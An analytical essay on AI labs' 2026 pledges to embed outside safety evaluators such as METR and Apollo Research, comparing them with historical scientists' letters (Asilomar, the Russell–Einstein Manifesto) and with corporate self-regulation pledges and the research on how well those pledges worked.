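Dario Amodei made the most specific promise of September 2026 in his essay of 12 September, not in the Accord. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

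On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work and would publish its results. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* describes them, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

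| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share nearly everything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before a substantive conversation with anyone else |
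| Publishing | Anthropic can request redactions only in a few categories set in advance | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which is a useful protection because readers would at least know that something was missing.

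Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, doesn't think this is like being an employee. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

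Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI has plausibly met the Accord but not Altman's pledge. He is glad OpenAI is embedding evaluators at all, since nobody forced it to, and he considers the four organisations credible. But he notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord and left out Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company is backing away from the pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's job looks more like contract work than oversight, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom, since it can set its own priorities in looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training in which a model learns from rewards.

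His distinction seems right. OpenAI signed a text that required an independent assessment of some kind, and it has arranged one. Its chief executive promised something much more demanding in a post, and the company hasn't delivered it yet. If people judge companies only by what they formally signed, OpenAI will look better than it should.

Anthropic has kept more of its promise, but critics doubt that the promise was worth much. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that it can stay only as long as Anthropic allows. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, although a bank can't make its supervisors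 leave.

Gyges wrote a month before METR's access began, so he couldn't judge how it worked in practice. He is right that METR can't make Anthropic do anything. But METR can publish what it finds, and if Anthropic ended its access, journalists and employees would want to know why. These checks only work if METR is willing to criticise people its staff know socially, and readers can't easily tell whether it is.

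Anthropic's choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to defend. Anthropic says that evaluators must be independent and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and Punto Informatico adds that they shouldn't receive funding from it. Yet Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic is also discussing arrangements with non-profits that would use their own money, which would avoid this problem but limit the work to what donors will fund.

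Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI don't seem to have announced anything comparable, but they have until the end of December and could hire an auditor without telling anyone. Amodei had proposed that every frontier company accept embedded evaluators.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, and he later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise".

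Outsiders can't tell who is right about the dismissals. But Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If that fear is common, it could be a bigger limit on what the assessors learn than any clause in their contracts, even if OpenAI fired the three for the reason it gave.

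## Scientists' letters and corporate pledges outside AI

It is too early to know how most AI companies' promises will turn out. But scientists have warned about their own work since the 1940s, and companies in other industries have signed enough pledges for researchers to compare signers with non-signers over several years.

### Two warnings about the bomb

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard circulated a petition among his colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, and 70 of them signed it. The signers wanted President Truman to give Japan the terms of surrender and a chance to accept them before he used atomic weapons. They had helped to build the bomb and had to persuade only Truman, but the petition had to go up the chain of command and never reached him. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. The petition was also secret, so it couldn't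 create public pressure, and the government didn't begin to declassify it until 1957.

Historians therefore give the petition no role in Truman's decision. He might well have refused anyway, since his advisers had already considered warning Japan first and decided against it. Szilard had been more successful in 1939, when he helped Albert Einstein write a private letter telling President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. An economist Roosevelt knew took it to the White House and explained it in person, and Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium that month. The letter had one signature, and it gave Roosevelt a reason to try to get a weapon before an enemy did, which governments are usually keen to do. Even so, the American programme stayed small until 1941, when British scientists reported that a bomb was feasible.

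Shortly before he died, Einstein signed another warning, the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signers called on world leaders to settle their conflicts peacefully because of the danger from nuclear weapons. Only the governments of the nuclear powers could do what the signers wanted, and they instead expanded their combined arsenals from a few thousand warheads in 1955 to about 70,000 by 1986.

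The signers also made a much smaller request, for a conference of scientists. The businessman Cyrus Eaton offered to pay for it, and it took place in 1957 in his birthplace, Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War kept meeting at Pugwash conferences for decades. The Pugwash organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had signed the manifesto and helped found the conferences.

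The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts like these helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on nuclear tests and missile defences. Other explanations are also plausible, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a year before they signed the 1963 test ban, and voters were worried about radioactive fallout. The conversations at Pugwash were private, so their effects are hard to trace. But if the manifesto influenced any treaty, it probably did so through the meetings that followed rather than through its appeal to world leaders.

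### The Berg letter and Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they call recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had combined DNA from a monkey tumour virus with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that after he lectured on this work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued about the hazards until midnight. Berg had planned next to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria that can live in the human gut, but he postponed this after colleagues objected.

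Two years later, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids decided to make their concerns public, according to *A Controversy On Tape*. Berg then organised a committee under the US National Academy of Sciences, and its members published a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the two types of experiment they wanted colleagues to stop voluntarily. One was giving bacteria resistance genes that their species didn't already have. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. They wrote that experiments linking other animal DNA to plasmids should "not be undertaken lightly" and called for a meeting to assess the risks.

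As far as anyone knows, researchers everywhere complied. The meeting took place seven months later at Asilomar, the California conference grounds that the Asilomar AI Principles are named after. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the scientists, lawyers, doctors and journalists who came agreed that an experiment's containment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. Most experiments could then resume.

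In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines. Anyone who ignored them could lose their grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his funding in 1981 after trying gene therapy on two patients abroad without approval.

Few historians dispute that the letter caused the pause, because scientists had been doing or planning these experiments and no law or accident stopped them. They disagree more about whether the outcome was good for the public. The historian Susan Wright has argued that by treating the issue as one of laboratory safety, the scientists kept control of the decisions and helped to prevent legislation. The organisers at Asilomar left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings.

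States dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The treaty was binding but had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running an enormous weapons programme. The scientists complied with their voluntary pause better than the Soviet Union did with the treaty, but they were also giving up much less.

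### A moratorium on edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos whose genes he had edited. Four months later, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos to produce a child, who could then pass the changes on. They would have let laboratory research continue, but wanted each government to promise not to allow heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years, while countries agreed on a framework for later decisions.

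Governments never adopted a global moratorium. The World Health Organization advised regulators that July not to allow such work until experts had properly considered its implications, and expert bodies later published standards for it. Some leading researchers, including Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of the editing technique, preferred strict regulation to a moratorium. In May 2025, three societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

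Yet scientists confirmed only one more birth in those six years, a third child from He's own experiment. It is early to judge, but the *Nature* letter probably contributed little to this restraint, since laws and He's three-year prison sentence in China explain it well enough. A 2020 survey found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing, many of them since long before the letter. In the US, Congress had barred regulators from considering applications since 2015.

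*Trust in Science*, published a year before He Jiankui's announcement, compares the Berg letter with warnings about editing embryos. In both cases, scientists talked informally, published a call for restraint in a journal, and then held a large conference. He Jiankui edited embryos anyway, so following the same steps wasn't enough to secure the restraint that followed Berg's letter.

### What Berg had that AI campaigners lack

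Berg and his co-signers were asking for a pause in their own work. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the cloning of genes in bacteria and had as much to gain as anyone from continuing. Signing against their own interests made their concern more credible, and nobody could accuse them of holding back a field they didn't understand. Their request was also narrow. Biologists who complied had plenty of other experiments to do and knew that a conference would soon review the pause. When the guidelines followed, NIH could enforce them without a new law because it already funded much of the research.

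| Letter | Did the signers do the work in question? | What did they want to stop? | Who could enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg letter (1974) | Yes | Two types of experiment, until a conference | NIH, through its grants |
| Pause letter (2023) | A few | Training beyond GPT-4, for at least six months | Governments, probably with new laws |
| Pacing the Frontier (2026) | Yes | Nothing yet | The US government, together with other countries |
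| Containment letter (2026) | Some | Outside network access for cyber-capable models, by default | Governments, probably with new laws |

Each AI letter lacks something that Berg's letter had. The signers of Pacing the Frontier have the same standing as Berg's group, but they didn't ask for a pause. The containment letter's signers made a narrow request, but most of the companies that would have to comply don't depend on a funder like NIH. These companies get their money from investors and customers, who mostly want better models sooner. The nearest equivalent to NIH may be the firms that supply chips and computing power, since training a frontier model takes a huge amount of both. But those firms would lose sales by refusing to supply a company, whereas NIH lost nothing by withholding a grant.

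Berg's group also had good timing, because it asked for a pause just before there was an industry to oppose it. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. The patents eventually earned over $200 million. Scientists who had waited ten years would have faced lobbyists and shareholders. The first AI letter, in 2015, came at a comparable moment, but its signers asked only for research. No one asked for a pause until 2023, when the industry was already planning to spend billions.

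Biologists also had little reason to cheat. An academic gets credit for an experiment only by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have exposed whoever did it. He Jiankui's announcement led to his arrest. An AI company can train a model, use it internally and profit from it without telling anyone. But only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so an inspector would have far fewer places to visit than NIH did.

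### Who signs corporate pledges

A company's record after it signs a pledge can be misleading about the pledge's effect. Suppose one company signs an environmental pledge and then cuts its emissions from 120 tonnes to 110, while another doesn't sign and cuts its own from 80 to 65. The signer can truthfully say that its emissions fell, and a critic that it still pollutes far more than its rival, but neither fact shows what the pledge did. Companies choose whether to sign, so signers may have differed from non-signers from the start, a problem called selection bias.

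Clean companies may sign a pledge because it requires no effort from them, which makes the pledge look effective. It can also look harmful, because dirty companies may sign for the good publicity. Comparing the changes in each company's emissions, which economists call a difference-in-differences comparison, helps. If the signer cut 10 tonnes and the non-signer 15, there is no sign that the pledge worked. The method still fails if the two companies' emissions were already on different trends, for instance if the signer joined because it was about to expand a dirty factory.

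Four studies have examined three well-known pledges. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme of the American chemical industry. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) studied the United Nations Global Compact, whose members endorse ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The other two studies concern a 2019 statement by the Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, whose signers committed to delivering value to employees, communities and other stakeholders as well as shareholders. *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2022) examined documents the signers' companies wrote afterwards, and *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) examined the companies' conduct.

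| Study | Sample | What it measured | Result for signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 3,606 plants of about 1,500 companies, 1987–1996 | Toxic emissions | Dirtier at the start and no faster to improve |
| Berliner and Prakash | 2,950 US companies, 42 of them members, 2000–2010 | Ratings on the environment and human rights | More good policies, but also more serious problems |
| Bebchuk and Tallarita | 128 signatory companies over two years, with no comparison group | Over 600 corporate documents | Almost no sign of a change |
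| Raghunandan and Rajgopal | 141 signatory companies and similar non-signers | Legal violations, carbon emissions, governance | Worse than their peers, with no improvement after signing |

### Chemicals and the Global Compact

The Chemical Manufacturers Association started Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains that when companies fail to regulate themselves, it often harms their whole industry. This gives companies a reason to act together, but it also gives each one a reason to leave the work to the others.

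All members of the association had to adopt Responsible Care's six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but didn't say by how much. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

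To compare plants fairly, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then predicted every plant's emissions from its size and its branch of the industry. The companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and to pollute more than predicted. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main analysis. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they are confident only that the programme didn't help its members improve faster. King and Lenox also admit that members may have reported their emissions more carefully.

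The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, which the association could have cited as success, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to companies outside it. If so, a pledge can improve an industry without improving the companies that sign it.

The UN launched the Global Compact in 2000. To join, a company needed little more than a letter of support from its chief executive. It then had to report on its progress every year, but nobody checked the reports. The Compact's director, Georg Kell, defended this by saying that the Compact "does not make judgments" and that it kept its entry barrier low so that companies with serious problems could join and learn from others.

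Berliner and Prakash tested whether members learned. They used ratings that list a company's strengths, such as recycling programmes and human rights policies, separately from its problems, such as hazardous waste and labour abuses by its suppliers. After joining, members' scores for strengths rose by 1.45 standard deviations more than non-members' scores, and their scores for problems rose by 0.71 more. When they compared members only with companies in the same sector that had similar sales and profits, the differences fell to 0.89 and 0.36. Writing a policy costs much less than cleaning up a factory, so they concluded that members were doing the easy things while benefiting from the UN's good reputation.

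The sample included only 42 members, so a few scandals could affect the result a lot. Activists may also have looked harder for problems at companies that joined. Berliner and Prakash found no evidence of extra scrutiny in the ratings of companies' problems, but their model for this check couldn't account for lasting differences between individual companies. It is safer to conclude that membership produced more paperwork and no visible reduction in harm.

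### The Business Roundtable's 181 signatures

From 1997, the Business Roundtable held that corporations exist mainly to serve their shareholders. In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement replacing this view. According to earlier research that Raghunandan and Rajgopal cite, almost none of them first asked their board of directors for approval, though a change in a company's purpose would seem to call for it.

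Shareholders soon submitted more than 40 proposals on how companies should implement the statement, and Bebchuk and Tallarita looked at how 26 companies responded. All 26 opposed the proposals, and most said outright that signing didn't require them to change anything. That would be true both of a company that never meant what it signed and of one that had always treated its workers well.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal's results make the more charitable interpretation less likely. They weighted the non-signers to resemble the signers in size and industry. Compared with this group, the signers broke environmental and labour laws more often and spent more on lobbying, and their record didn't improve relative to their peers after they signed. The 59 companies that signed later were no worse than non-signers, though there were too few of them to be sure. The years after signing also included the pandemic,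 which disrupted normal business.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Signatories also had better scores from Refinitiv, a firm that rates companies on social and environmental conduct. The scores are weak evidence, because Raghunandan and Rajgopal report that such ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses and don't match its legal record. Leaving Russia was a real action that cost companies money, but the difference was small, and signatories may already have been more exposed to public criticism.

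### Inspectors and expulsions

Expelling members doesn't help much if the grounds are trivial. Arent Fox's *UN Global Compact Announces Its Expulsion of Business Participants* reports that the Compact expelled 657 companies in 2014. At least in the second half of the year, it expelled them for failing to file progress reports two years in a row, so a company with terrible factories could stay if it filed on time.

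Pledges seem to work better when outsiders inspect compliance. Responsible Care began to use outside monitors in 2005. Berliner and Prakash cite a later study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, which found that members then began to pollute less than non-members. The monitoring is a likely cause, because the industry and the codes' basic aims stayed the same, although other things changed between the 1990s and the 2000s. The evidence on ISO 14001, an environmental standard that relies on outside audits, is less consistent. Some studies found that certified plants polluted less or obeyed the law better, and others found no effect.

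Berliner and Prakash also mention a programme that seems to have worked without penalties. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to cut their emissions of 17 toxic chemicals, with targets of 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Participants reduced their emissions more than non-participants did. The law already required companies to publish their figures, so anyone could check their progress. Precise targets and compulsory data may partly substitute for penalties.

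The most encouraging example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who considers it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The institute could pass its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It did so twice, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

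AI companies have agreed to outside auditors under the White House Accord, so their arrangement is closer to Responsible Care after 2005 than before it. There are also few of them, as there were few nuclear operators. But an American power company in the 1980s could shut down a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival, because regulation limited competition. An AI company that stops to fix a problem has no such protection, and its auditors aren't backed by a regulator that can order it to stop.
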